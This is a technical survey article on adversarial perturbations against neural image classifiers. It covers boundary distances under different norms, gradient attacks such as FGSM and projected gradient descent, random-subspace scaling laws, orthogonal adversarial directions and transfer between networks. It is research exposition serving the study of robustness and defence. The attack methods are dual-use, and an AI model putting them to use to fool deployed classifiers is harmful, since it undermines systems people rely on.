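# The geometry of adversarial perturbations and the search for the smallest one

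## Classifiers, decision boundaries and the smallest perturbation

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "whale" or "7". Most current classifiers are neural networks, and they make few mistakes on ordinary pictures. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that, for every picture they tried, they could make the network give a wrong label with a change that was hard for a person to see. They called the altered picture an adversarial example. The perturbation is the vector of changes from the original picture to the altered one.

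Such changes matter for security because an attacker can search for them. They also raise geometric questions. A picture with 784 pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, and the inputs that the classifier gets wrong fill some part of that space. The size of the smallest harmful change and the difficulty of finding it depend on how near this part is to a given picture, how wide it is, how its boundary curves and whether it is connected. Researchers have mostly used three collections of labelled pictures: MNIST (handwritten digits, 784 grey pixels each), CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes, 3,072 numbers each) and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs).

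### Scores, regions and norms

A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class and labels an input x with the highest-scoring class. The inputs that share a label form a decision region. Neighbouring regions meet at the decision boundary, where the two top scores are equal. For a correctly labelled input x, the error set contains every input that the classifier labels differently from x. The boundary distance of x is the length of the shortest step from x into that set.

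A perturbation's size depends on the norm used to measure it, and four norms are common. The l0 norm counts the changed coordinates (it is not a true norm, because doubling a perturbation does not change the count). The l1 norm sums the absolute changes, the l2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any coordinate.

The choice of norm makes a large difference in high dimensions. If a perturbation changes all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, its l2 norm is 0.28 and its l-infinity norm is 0.01. A perturbation that changes one pixel by 0.28 has the same l2 norm, but its l-infinity norm is 28 times as large and its l1 norm is 1/28 as large.

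### The problem

For a correctly classified input x, the task is to find the perturbation δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to: the label of x + δ differs from the label of x, and every pixel of x + δ lies between 0 and 1.

Szegedy and colleagues first posed the smallest-perturbation problem using the l2 norm and a target label fixed in advance. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, accept any wrong label and any of the four norms. The smallest perturbation that produces any wrong label is the smallest among the solutions for all possible targets. On the decision boundary two scores tie, so strictly the label changes only just beyond it, but most authors count the tie as a change.

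A minimum-norm attack is an algorithm that searches for this smallest δ. A fixed-budget attack searches for any perturbation of size at most ε that causes an error, and stops when it finds one. Researchers use both to estimate robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under every perturbation of size up to ε. Plotting that share against ε gives the robustness curve. The whole curve could be drawn from the boundary distances of all test inputs, because its height at ε is the share of test inputs that are correctly classified and have a boundary distance greater than ε.

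### The linear case

The smallest perturbation has an exact formula when the classifier is linear and has two classes. Such a classifier computes a score f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b a constant, and the sign of f decides the label. The boundary is then the flat surface w·x + b = 0. In the l2 norm, the nearest boundary point to x is the foot of the perpendicular from x. The perturbation that moves x to this point is −f(x)w/‖w‖₂², and its length is |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses this projection in its attack.

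Other norms need the dual norm. The dual norm of w is the largest value that w·δ can take when δ has norm at most 1, a definition that *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) states for arbitrary norms. Put differently, it is the most that a perturbation of unit size can move the score. The l2 norm is its own dual, while l1 and l-infinity are dual to each other. The distance formula follows in two steps, which Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, set out. To reach the boundary, δ must change the score by exactly −f(x). But a perturbation of size ‖δ‖ changes the score by at most ‖δ‖ times the dual norm of w. So ‖δ‖ must be at least

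|w·x + b| / (dual norm of w),

and a δ that uses its size as efficiently as possible attains this value.

Let w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4). The score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20.

| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of w | Boundary distance | Perturbation | Nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | 5 | 4 | (−2.4, −3.2) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| l-infinity | 3 + 4 = 7 | 20/7 ≈ 2.86 | (−20/7, −20/7) | (1/7, 8/7) |
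| l1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | 5 | (0, −5) | (3, −1) |

The three norms pick three different points on the same line. To see why, we can use a picture from the proof in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018), in which a ball around x grows until it first touches the boundary. In l-infinity the ball is a square (a hypercube in higher dimensions), and it touches at a corner, where every coordinate has moved by the same amount. In l1 the ball is a diamond whose corners lie on the axes, so the whole change goes into the coordinate with the largest weight. On real images, l-infinity perturbations therefore appear as faint noise over all pixels, while l1 perturbations strongly alter a few pixels. The formula does not cover l0. In this example the l0 distance is 1, because a large enough change to either coordinate alone reaches the line.

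Limits on pixel values can change the smallest perturbation. Suppose that coordinates in the example cannot fall below zero. The point (3, −1) is then out of bounds, and the smallest l1 perturbation lowers the second coordinate by 4 and the first by 4/3, for a total of 16/3 ≈ 5.33. The l0 distance rises to 2, and the other two distances do not change. For a linear classifier, the smallest perturbation is still easy to find under such limits.

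With more than two classes, each rival class contributes one flat piece of boundary, and the decision region of the current label is a polyhedron. For each rival, the formula divides the difference between the two classes' scores by the dual norm of the difference between their weight vectors. The smallest result is the distance to the boundary. The nearest rival is not always the class with the second-highest score, because a lower-scoring class can be closer if its weight difference has a larger dual norm.

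### Networks that are linear in pieces

Many neural networks are piecewise linear. A ReLU network alternates linear maps with the function max(0, z), which it applies to each hidden unit separately. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive, the whole network is a single linear map plus a constant. The inputs that leave the same units at zero form a polytope, called a linear region, and these regions tile the input space. Croce and colleagues note that running the network once on an input x is enough to determine both the linear map that holds around x and the walls of its region.

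The number of regions grows exponentially with the input dimension and the size of the network, according to *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026). Gaines and Bi also proved that in a fully connected ReLU network, for almost every choice of weights, regions have on average at most twice as many neighbours as the input has dimensions. For MNIST, the average is at most 1,568 neighbours, however wide or deep the network is.

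The linear formula applies exactly within one region. If the distance it gives is no greater than the distance from x to the region's nearest wall, it is also the distance to the decision boundary of the entire network. In normally trained networks the regions are small, and the nearest boundary point may lie several regions away, where different linear maps apply. The formula then gives only a local estimate, and computing the true minimum is NP-hard in general.

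### Following the gradient

Most attacks use the input gradient instead of an exact solution. This vector gives the rate at which some output of the network changes as each pixel changes. The gradient of a linear score is w at every point, while a network's gradient varies from point to point. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes it with little computation. Attackers usually take the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as the network gives less weight to the correct label.

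Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest such attack, the fast gradient sign method. It moves every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of that pixel's slope:

x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x).

For a linear classifier with two classes, the fast gradient sign method gives the most damaging perturbation of its l-infinity size. For a network, this is guaranteed only for the linear approximation at x. Even so, with ε = 0.25 the method made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the test images. For l2 perturbations, the fast gradient method takes a step of length ε along the gradient itself. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) uses this variant for much of its work.

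At each iteration, projected gradient descent computes a fresh gradient at the current point, takes a small step to raise the loss, and then projects back to the nearest point within distance ε of the original. In l-infinity, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start the attack from random points within the allowed distance and treat the fast gradient sign method as its one-step case.

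The same attacks are used in adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples generated against it during training. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and on their one-step adversarial versions, and their MNIST network's error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues formulated adversarial training as a min-max problem. An inner search looks for the perturbation of size at most ε that raises the loss most, and an outer search adjusts the weights to lower the loss at that point. With projected gradient descent as the inner search, their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they ran.

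### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

In the example above, both weights are positive, so the fast gradient sign method with ε = 3 lowers both coordinates by 3. It arrives at (0, 1), where the score is −1 and the label has changed. The distance to the boundary is therefore at most 3 in l-infinity (the true value is about 2.86), at most 4.24 in l2 (true value 4) and at most 6 in l1 (true value 5).

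An adversarial example gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest member of the error set, but it doesn't show whether a closer one exists. A lower bound requires an argument about every input within some radius, which no finite number of failed attacks can provide when the inputs form a continuum. Scionis and colleagues therefore treat the result of every minimum-norm attack as an upper bound on the true minimum. A robustness curve drawn from attacks lies on or above the true curve, so a high value can result from a weak attack as well as a strong defence.

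Repeating an attack from different starting points helps only up to a point. Mądry and colleagues restarted projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist.

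### Two early pictures of the error set

Szegedy and colleagues thought of adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" of very low probability. Their experiments with random noise made this plausible. For one small MNIST network, adversarial perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square) reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise about five times as large caused errors on only 5% of images. To explain how errors could be so close to the images and yet rarely be hit by chance, they suggested that the errors might be both extremely rare and dense, like the rational numbers among the reals.

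Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, made the analogy concrete with a classifier meant to separate positive from negative numbers that misclassifies every rational number. A number drawn at random is almost never rational, so the classifier passes any ordinary test, yet every input has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. They object that nothing explains why training would produce such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues had pointed only to the strong non-linearity of deep networks as an explanation.

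One of the 2013 results already fit poorly with the pocket explanation. The researchers computed perturbations for one network and enlarged them to a size of 0.1 per pixel. These perturbations caused errors on 43% of images in a second network trained on entirely different pictures, while noise of the same size caused errors on 2.7%. It is hard to see why two networks would share so many errors if the errors sat in tiny pockets peculiar to each network.

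Goodfellow and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite explanation, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. If a linear score has n weights of average magnitude m, then moving every pixel by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by εmn. The shift grows with the number of pixels, although no single pixel moves by more than ε. Since mn is the l1 norm of the weight vector w, setting the shift equal to the magnitude of the score and solving for ε gives the l-infinity distance to the decision boundary. In their clearest example, a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had an error of 99% on images perturbed by the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.25.

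On this view, errors fill broad regions, and a perturbation causes one if it points roughly along the gradient of the loss and is long enough. When the researchers varied ε along the gradient-sign direction from an MNIST digit, the wrong labels persisted over long, unbroken ranges. Different networks would share errors because each resembles the linear classifier one would get from the same data. To test this, the researchers gave two shallow models adversarial examples made for a deep network. When the deep network and the shallow model were both wrong, a linear model chose the same wrong class as the deep network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a model built from localised, strongly non-linear units. The researchers acknowledged that linearity did not explain every shared mistake.

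Later measurements of the size of adversarial regions support Goodfellow and colleagues over the view that these regions are small pockets. The evidence for their linear explanation is weaker. In its strict form, the explanation requires an input and its fast-gradient adversarial example to lie in the same linear region, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not. The paper also found that gradient-sign directions crossed more regions than random directions did, and it takes this as a refutation. That conclusion seems too strong, because a count of crossings does not measure how much the slope changes at each one, and a network could still be nearly linear along a path through many regions with similar slopes. Testing the looser claim, that the slope at x remains a useful guide for some distance, requires measuring how far the network departs from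 linearity.

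## Attacks confined to random directions and subspaces

Random perturbations offer one way to measure how far a network departs from linearity. If the decision boundary near an input is flat, simple geometry determines how large a random perturbation must be to cross it, and researchers can compare real networks with that prediction. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) studied the difference between random and adversarial perturbations for linear classifiers.

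### One random direction

Suppose the boundary near x is flat and lies at l2 distance r, and let u be the unit vector from x towards the nearest point on it. The smallest perturbation is ru. A step of length t along another unit vector v moves t(u·v) closer to the boundary, so it reaches the boundary when t = r/(u·v). If v points away from the boundary, −v points towards it, so a search in both directions along the line needs a step of length r/|u·v|.

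The squares of the d coordinates of v add up to 1. When v is random, no coordinate is favoured, so each square averages 1/d, including that of the coordinate along u. The typical size of u·v is therefore 1/√d, and the step needed is about r√d.

For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55. A random step is almost entirely parallel to the boundary. The chance of crossing rises steeply with the step's length, because u·v is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√d. Noise of length 10r crosses the boundary about once in 70 million draws, noise of length 24r about once in 100, and noise of length 55r about once in six.

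In an early experiment on MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues found a 5% error rate under noise five times as large as the adversarial perturbations. This low rate seemed to fit the idea of tiny pockets, but it doesn't require them, because a flat boundary would make such errors even rarer. With a flat boundary, noise would change the label of an image at the average distance about once in 100 million draws, so the 5% presumably came from images much closer to the boundary than average.

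Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, ran the calculation in the other direction. They added Gaussian noise, which changes every coordinate independently with standard deviation σ, and asked how close the boundary must be to the original input if a fraction μ of the noisy copies get a wrong label. For a flat boundary, the distance is −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, this distance is 0.23 in any number of dimensions. The typical length of the noise, σ√d, grows with the dimension d, from 0.17 in three dimensions to 5.54 in 3,072. In 3,072 dimensions, a 1% error rate therefore implies an error more than 20 times closer to the input than a typical noisy copy.

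Ford and colleagues then tested several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to what a flat boundary would predict. An adversarially trained network deviated most from this prediction, and its errors were farther away than its noise results implied. Because the attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error, some errors may be closer than predicted.

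The prediction can mislead because noise errors towards one class give little information about the distance to another. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to an ImageNet picture of a panda, the model classified 0.1% of the noisy copies as "miniature poodle", which implies a boundary with that class at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at the poodle label found an error at 0.189, reasonably close to the prediction, but an attack free to choose any label found an error at 0.024, where the model's label was "indri".

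### Random subspaces

An attacker who can combine k random directions needs a much smaller perturbation. Let V be a random k-dimensional subspace. Within V, the quickest way to the boundary is along the projection of u onto V, and each unit of length advances by the length of that projection. The squared length of the projection is a sum of k squared coordinates that average 1/d each, so it averages k/d. The smallest perturbation in V that reaches the boundary therefore has length of about

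r√(d/k).

For d = 3,072 this gives:

| Dimension k of the subspace | Share of all dimensions | Typical distance to the boundary | Range for the middle 80% of random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 55r | 34r to 440r |
| 30 | 1% | 10r | 8.7r to 12r |
| 300 | 10% | 3.2r | 3.1r to 3.4r |
| 3,072 | 100% | r | r |

An attacker who gives up 90% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only 3.2 times as long. The range of required lengths also narrows as k grows, since a sum of many squared coordinates varies proportionally less than a single one. The advantage comes entirely from searching within V, because noise drawn at random from V is still a random direction in the full space and needs a length of about r√d.

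### Curved boundaries

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, call the worst perturbation within a random subspace "semi-random noise". For linear classifiers with any number of classes, they proved upper and lower bounds on its length that are both proportional to r√(d/k). With ten classes, d = 3,072 and k = 300, the length is between 2.8r and 3.8r with probability at least 97.8%. The bounds for a single direction must be far apart, given the wide range in the first row of the table.

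They then extended the result to boundaries with small curvature. They measure curvature with balls that touch the boundary between two classes at a point and lie entirely on one side of it. Each boundary point has a largest such ball on each side, and R is the smallest of these balls' radii. The theorem requires R to be at least 5r·d/k times a constant greater than 1. For d = 3,072, this means R must be more than 51r when k = 300 and more than 512r when k = 30.

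The condition is stricter for small subspaces because their perturbations travel farther sideways. At a sideways distance s from the point of contact, a sphere of radius R has curved away from its tangent plane by about s²/(2R). A perturbation in V travels sideways by nearly r√(d/k), where the boundary has curved away by about r²d/(2kR). This is small compared with r only if R is much larger than rd/(2k). When the condition holds for every rival class near enough to matter, the bounds from the linear case still hold if the lower one is multiplied by 0.875 and the upper one by 1.45.

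This kind of curvature is hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions, so Fawzi and colleagues checked the condition indirectly, by drawing two-dimensional slices through the boundary. The boundary looked nearly straight except at junctions where two rival classes met. The theorem allows such junctions, since it restricts only the boundary between each pair of classes. They also tested the law on two small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and two larger ones, VGG-F and VGG-19, for ImageNet. For each of 1,000 images per network, they drew a new random subspace and divided the distance they found by r√(d/k).

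The average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.01 when the subspace had a quarter of the dimensions, and between 1.04 and 1.10 when it had a hundredth. Ratios for individual images varied more. At a hundredth of the dimensions, their standard deviation was 0.06 for VGG-F and 0.34 for the MNIST network, whose subspaces had only about eight dimensions. These results are strong evidence for the scaling but weaker evidence about the distances themselves, because r and the distance in the subspace came from similar attacks. If both attacks overestimated the distance by the same factor, the error would cancel in the ratio.

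In one ImageNet example, random noise had to be about 400 times as long as the smallest perturbation to change the label from "cauliflower" to "artichoke", and it was plainly visible. Searching a random ten-dimensional subspace reduced the required length by a factor of about √10 and made the change much harder to notice.

### Other norms

The argument so far uses Euclidean length, but Franceschi and colleagues worked out the one-direction case for noise drawn uniformly from the unit ball of other norms. For a linear classifier with weights w, l-infinity noise must be about ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the label. If w points in a random direction, this ratio is about 0.8√d. If the classifier depends on a single pixel, the ratio is 1, because only the noise in that pixel matters and it does nearly as much damage as an attack. For l1 noise and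 typical weights, the ratio is √d multiplied by √(2 ln d). On VGG-19, these formulas gave good predictions of the noise size at which 1.5% of random draws changed the label.

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) ran projected gradient descent in subspaces of various dimensions and under different norms. They attacked a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet. For each image, they picked pixel coordinates at random and let the attack change only those. For MNIST in the l2 norm, they also tried subspaces with a uniformly random orientation and got similar results. They recorded the share of images misclassified for many combinations of perturbation limit ε and subspace dimension.

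Success fell substantially only when the attack could change less than about 10% of the coordinates. More strikingly, the curves for different dimensions nearly coincided when the researchers plotted success against

ε · (dim V / dim X)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Here X is the whole input space and p is the order of the norm that limits the perturbation. Two attacks with the same value of this product succeed about equally often, even if one changes many coordinates slightly and the other changes a few by a large amount.

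The exponent comes from the dual norm of w, which limits how far an attack can move a linear score. When the attack may change only k of the d coordinates, the dual norm is (Σ|wᵢ|^q)^(1/q), summed over those k coordinates. Choosing them at random keeps, on average, a fraction k/d of the full sum, so the norm shrinks to about (k/d)^(1/q) of its full value.

In l2, q is 2 and the exponent is 1/2, which gives the √(d/k) law again, so an attack limited to 1% of the coordinates needs ten times the ε. In l-infinity, q is 1 and the exponent is 1, so the same attack needs 100 times the ε. An l2 attack with fewer pixels can change each remaining pixel more without increasing the total length of the perturbation. An l-infinity attack already changes every pixel by the full ε, so it can make up for the forbidden pixels only by raising ε. If ε = 0.01 is enough with all pixels, an attack on 1% of them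 would need ε = 1, the entire range from black to white.

The l-infinity exponent applies only to subspaces made of pixel coordinates. Godfrey and colleagues state that their derivation needs such subspaces for every norm except l2. This explains an apparent conflict with Franceschi and colleagues, who find that random l-infinity noise must be about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation, rather than d times. Franceschi and colleagues change all pixels at once, whereas a one-dimensional subspace in Godfrey and colleagues' main experiments is a single pixel.

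The formula fails for the l1 norm. An l1 attack on a linear classifier relies on a single weight, the largest among the k permitted coordinates, and the averaging argument behind the formula applies to sums rather than to a maximum. The dual of l1 is the l-infinity norm, so q is infinite, the exponent 1/q is zero, and the formula wrongly implies that the number of permitted coordinates makes no difference. A random selection will usually miss the largest weight of all, and how much this weakens the attack depends on how the weights are distributed.

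Godfrey and colleagues estimated this loss by assuming normally distributed weights. For MNIST, their estimate implies that an attack on 78 of the 784 pixels needs about 1.3 times the ε of an unrestricted attack, and an attack on eight pixels about 2.1 times. Correcting for the loss brought the measured curves closer together at the lowest dimensions but went too far at low to medium ones. The l1 experiments are also less reliable. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the success rate sometimes fell as ε grew, although a larger limit permits every perturbation that a smaller one does. The researchers suspected a problem with their optimiser.

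### What success in a random subspace implies

Godfrey and colleagues think the match with a linear classifier supports Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation. The match is good evidence that the boundary is nearly flat along random directions, but the boundary could still curve strongly along a few others. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, observed this pattern in CIFAR-10 networks, whose boundaries curved much less within random subspaces than within subspaces spanned by directions that an attack had found.

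By the square-root law, an attack restricted to few dimensions can succeed even if the error set is not unusually rich. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) cites an attack on ImageNet classifiers that succeeds more than 98.6% of the time while changing as few as 1,665 random coordinates out of about 150,000. For a flat boundary, a random subspace of that size contains an error at about 9.5 times the smallest l2 distance. If the smallest perturbation is far below what a person can see, one 9.5 times as long may still be hard to notice.

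Dohmatob and colleagues used this reasoning to derive lower bounds on the share of inputs that an attack in a given subspace can move across the boundary. The bounds depend on how quickly the gradient changes from point to point and on how much of its direction lies in the subspace, which is about √(k/d) for a random subspace. In a test on MNIST zeros and eights, the success rates of attacks in random subspaces were at or above the bounds.

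Finding errors in a small random subspace therefore doesn't show that the error set has a special shape there. The distance to those errors should be compared with r√(d/k), the distance expected for a random subspace. For CIFAR-10, this is about 10r when k = 30, so a 30-dimensional subspace that contains errors at 2r must be unusually well aligned with the direction to the boundary. This can happen when an attacker uses the network's gradients to choose the subspace.

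## Counting independent adversarial directions around one input

In the linear view of Goodfellow and colleagues, a long enough perturbation causes an error in any direction that has a positive inner product with the gradient of the loss. Infinitely many directions meet this condition, but most are nearly the same as others, so researchers count independent ones by looking for directions that are orthogonal to each other.

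Tramèr and colleagues were the first to count the independent adversarial directions around an input. They wanted to explain transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one network to fool another. If a network's errors near an input extend in many independent directions, they are more likely to overlap with another network's errors.

### How many directions one gradient allows

The gradient-aligned adversarial subspace method replaces the loss near x with its linear approximation, so a perturbation δ raises the loss by g·δ, where g is the gradient at x. The aim is to find as many mutually orthogonal perturbations as possible that each have l2 length at most ε and raise the loss by at least γ, the increase thought to be enough to change the label.

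A short lemma gives the largest possible number of orthogonal directions. Suppose g is scaled to length 1, and k orthogonal unit vectors each have an inner product of at least α with it, for some positive α. Then k is at most 1/α². If we take the k vectors as axes, their inner products with g are coordinates of g. The squares of all the coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so the squares of these k add up to at most 1. Each square is at least α², so kα² ≤ 1.

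The limit can be reached. Let k be the smaller of 1/α² and the input dimension d, rounded down to a whole number. Take k perpendicular axes and rotate them together until their diagonal, (1, …, 1)/√k, points along g. Each axis then has an inner product of 1/√k with g, which is at least α. In three dimensions, the axes are like the three edges that meet at the bottom corner of a cube balanced on that corner. Each edge is 54.7° from vertical, so its inner product with the vertical is 1/√3.

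A step of length ε along a unit vector v reaches a flat boundary at distance r if v·u is at least r/ε, where u is the direction of the nearest boundary point. Setting α = r/ε in the lemma gives the number of orthogonal directions:

k = (ε/r)², rounded down, and never more than d.

Doubling the budget therefore quadruples the count. The table applies the formula to MNIST, where d is 784, and also gives the chance that a single random step of the same length crosses the boundary.

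| Budget ε | Orthogonal directions that reach the boundary | Angle of each with the gradient | Chance for one random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1 | 0° | practically zero |
| 2r | 4 | 60° | practically zero |
| 5r | 25 | 78.5° | about 1 in 100 million |
| 10r | 100 | 84.3° | about 1 in 400 |
| 28r | 784 | 88° | about 1 in 6 |

In the last row, the budget is r√d, the typical length at which a random step reaches a flat boundary.

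The count depends on the budget as much as on the network, so "the dimension of the adversarial subspace" means little without ε and r. The count also differs from the dimension of the error set. Behind a flat boundary, the errors fill a half-space, which has all d dimensions whatever the budget. A third quantity is the dimension of the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimate this at about 3,060 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions.

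The 2017 paper by Tramèr and colleagues gives an inverted formula for α, ε‖g‖/γ. A perturbation of length ε whose direction has inner product α with the unit gradient raises the loss by εα‖g‖, so raising the loss by γ requires α = γ/(ε‖g‖). With ε = 5, ‖g‖ = 2 and γ = 2, the correct value is 0.2, which allows 25 directions. The printed formula gives 5, which is impossible because the inner product of two unit vectors cannot exceed 1.

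Their verbal summary has the same reversal, with the count growing with γ and shrinking with ε. The count is (ε‖g‖/γ)², so it grows with the budget ε and the steepness of the loss ‖g‖, and falls as the required increase γ rises. The lemma and its proof are correct, and Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues later stated the relation correctly in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017).

### The counts on MNIST

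Nobody knows in advance which γ will change the label, so Tramèr and colleagues tried several values for each image, ran the network on the perturbed images and kept the set with the most errors. A smaller γ allows more directions, but each one points less directly towards the boundary and is more likely to fall short of it.

Perturbations of l2 length up to 5 were made for one network (the source) and tested on a second (the target). This was done for a pair of fully connected networks, where the target was deeper than the source, and for a pair of convolutional networks.

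| Networks | Orthogonal directions that fool the source (average) | Of these, directions that also fool the target | Random points in the span that fool the source | Random points in the span that fool the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

For the most vulnerable images, the fully connected source had more than 200 directions.

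A budget of 5 is large for these networks. In a related experiment, Tramèr and colleagues measured an average distance of 1.64 to the boundary of an ordinary fully connected network, along the direction of a one-step gradient attack. For a flat boundary at that distance, the formula allows only nine directions. Part of the gap comes from averaging, because an image at half the distance has four times as many directions and raises the average. The distance of 1.64 is also an upper bound on the true boundary distance, and a shorter distance would allow more directions. The clipping of pixel values is a third possible cause, discussed under a later objection.

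If the boundary were flat, random points drawn evenly from the whole span would succeed at most half the time, because for every direction that approaches the boundary, the opposite direction moves away from it. The paper describes the draws only as random, but mixtures with positive weights would easily explain the 99% success rate. When k orthogonal unit vectors each have inner product 1/√k with the gradient, every positive mixture of them, rescaled to unit length, has an inner product with the gradient at least as large. All such mixtures therefore cross a flat boundary if the original vectors do.

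Positive mixtures would also explain why the convolutional target misclassified 63% of the random points but only about 15% of the original directions. When an attacker uses as many directions as the budget allows, each one barely crosses the source's boundary. With 15 directions, each has an inner product of 0.26 with the gradient, while a typical random positive mixture has about 0.8. The mixture therefore goes about three times as far towards the source's boundary and has a better chance of also crossing the target's. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues later remarked that the perturbations form a cone rather than a subspace, since every subspace contains the zero vector, which is not adversarial.

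### Many directions in l-infinity, and a misleading gradient

The 2017 construction works only for l2, because rotating a vector generally changes its l-infinity norm. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues solved the l-infinity case with regular Hadamard matrices. These are square tables of +1s and −1s whose rows are orthogonal and have the same sum, which is √k for a table with k rows.

For k = 4, the construction amounts to dividing the pixels at random into four equal groups. Each of the four perturbations moves every pixel by ε, following the sign of the gradient in three groups and opposing it in the fourth, which is a different group each time. Any two perturbations agree on half the pixels and disagree on the other half, so they are orthogonal. Each keeps 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 = 1/√4 of the gradient-sign step's effect. A simpler scheme, in which each perturbation changes only its own group of pixels,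 would keep a quarter.

In general, each of the k perturbations keeps, on average, 1/√k of the full effect, and no construction matches the gradient's signs more closely. The number of directions that cross a flat boundary is therefore again about (ε/r)², with ε and r both measured in the l-infinity norm.

The researchers applied the method to 500 correctly classified ImageNet images and stopped at 100 directions per image. For an ordinary Inception v3 network, they found more than 50 directions for 30% of the images. They also tested a version adversarially trained with one-step attacks. At the larger perturbation budgets, about 80% of the images had no adversarial direction aligned with the gradient for this network, and most of the others had at least 90.

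Images with a count of zero may still be vulnerable. A one-step attack with ε = 16/256 fooled this network on 26.6% of images, but the error rate rose to 64.8% when the attack took a small random step before computing the gradient. One-step training had made the loss curve sharply near the images, so the gradient there was a poor predictor of errors farther out. A gradient-aligned search can therefore miss many adversarial directions on such a network. The low counts for networks trained on adversarial examples from several other networks should be read with the same caution. Those networks resisted transferred attacks better, but iterative attacks that used the networks' own gradients still succeeded about as often as before.

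### How far apart two networks' boundaries lie

Whether a perturbation transfers depends on where the second model's boundary lies along the same line. Tramèr and colleagues measured this on MNIST for a logistic regression model, a support vector machine and a fully connected network. From each test image, they moved in steps of 0.05 towards an adversarial example, the nearest test image of another class, or a random input with a different label, until the model's label changed. The gap between two models is the difference between the distances at which their labels change.

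For most pairs of models and all three kinds of direction, the gap was smaller than the distance from the image to the first model's boundary. For logistic regression, for example, the boundary was about 4 away in the direction of the nearest image of another class, while the gaps to the other models were below 1. The exception was the support vector machine, whose adversarial directions led to much larger gaps. The researchers attributed this to how their implementation handled more than two classes.

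For two ordinary fully connected networks, the average distance to the first network's boundary in the adversarial direction was 1.64, and the average gap between the two networks' boundaries was 0.32. An attacker who goes about 20% beyond the first boundary will therefore often cross the second too. When the second network was adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63. The two averages then add up to 2.27, less than half the budget of 5. This kind of adversarial training moved the boundary only a little, even though it made direct gradient attacks much less effective.

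Large adversarial regions do not guarantee transfer. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear model and a quadratic model to separate 3s from 7s, and perturbations of length 4 transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then changed the data so that two central pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and equal signs in every 7. The product of these pixels identifies the class perfectly, but only the quadratic model can compute it. Ordinary gradient perturbations still fooled the linear model, and changes to the two central pixels fooled the quadratic one, but neither worked on the other model. Transfer therefore requires the models to rely on similar features of the data and have boundaries close to the images.

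### A greedy search for the nearest directions

Paiton and colleagues later counted directions differently. They first looked for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then the shortest one orthogonal to the first, then the shortest one orthogonal to both, and so on. The search was greedy because they fixed each perturbation before looking for the next.

At every step, a general-purpose optimiser minimised

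1/(loss at x + δ) + κ‖δ‖,

where a binary search set the weight κ. The perturbation had to produce a wrong label, keep every pixel between 0 and 1 and be orthogonal to all earlier perturbations. The optimiser cannot guarantee the shortest solution for a deep network, so every length it finds is an upper bound.

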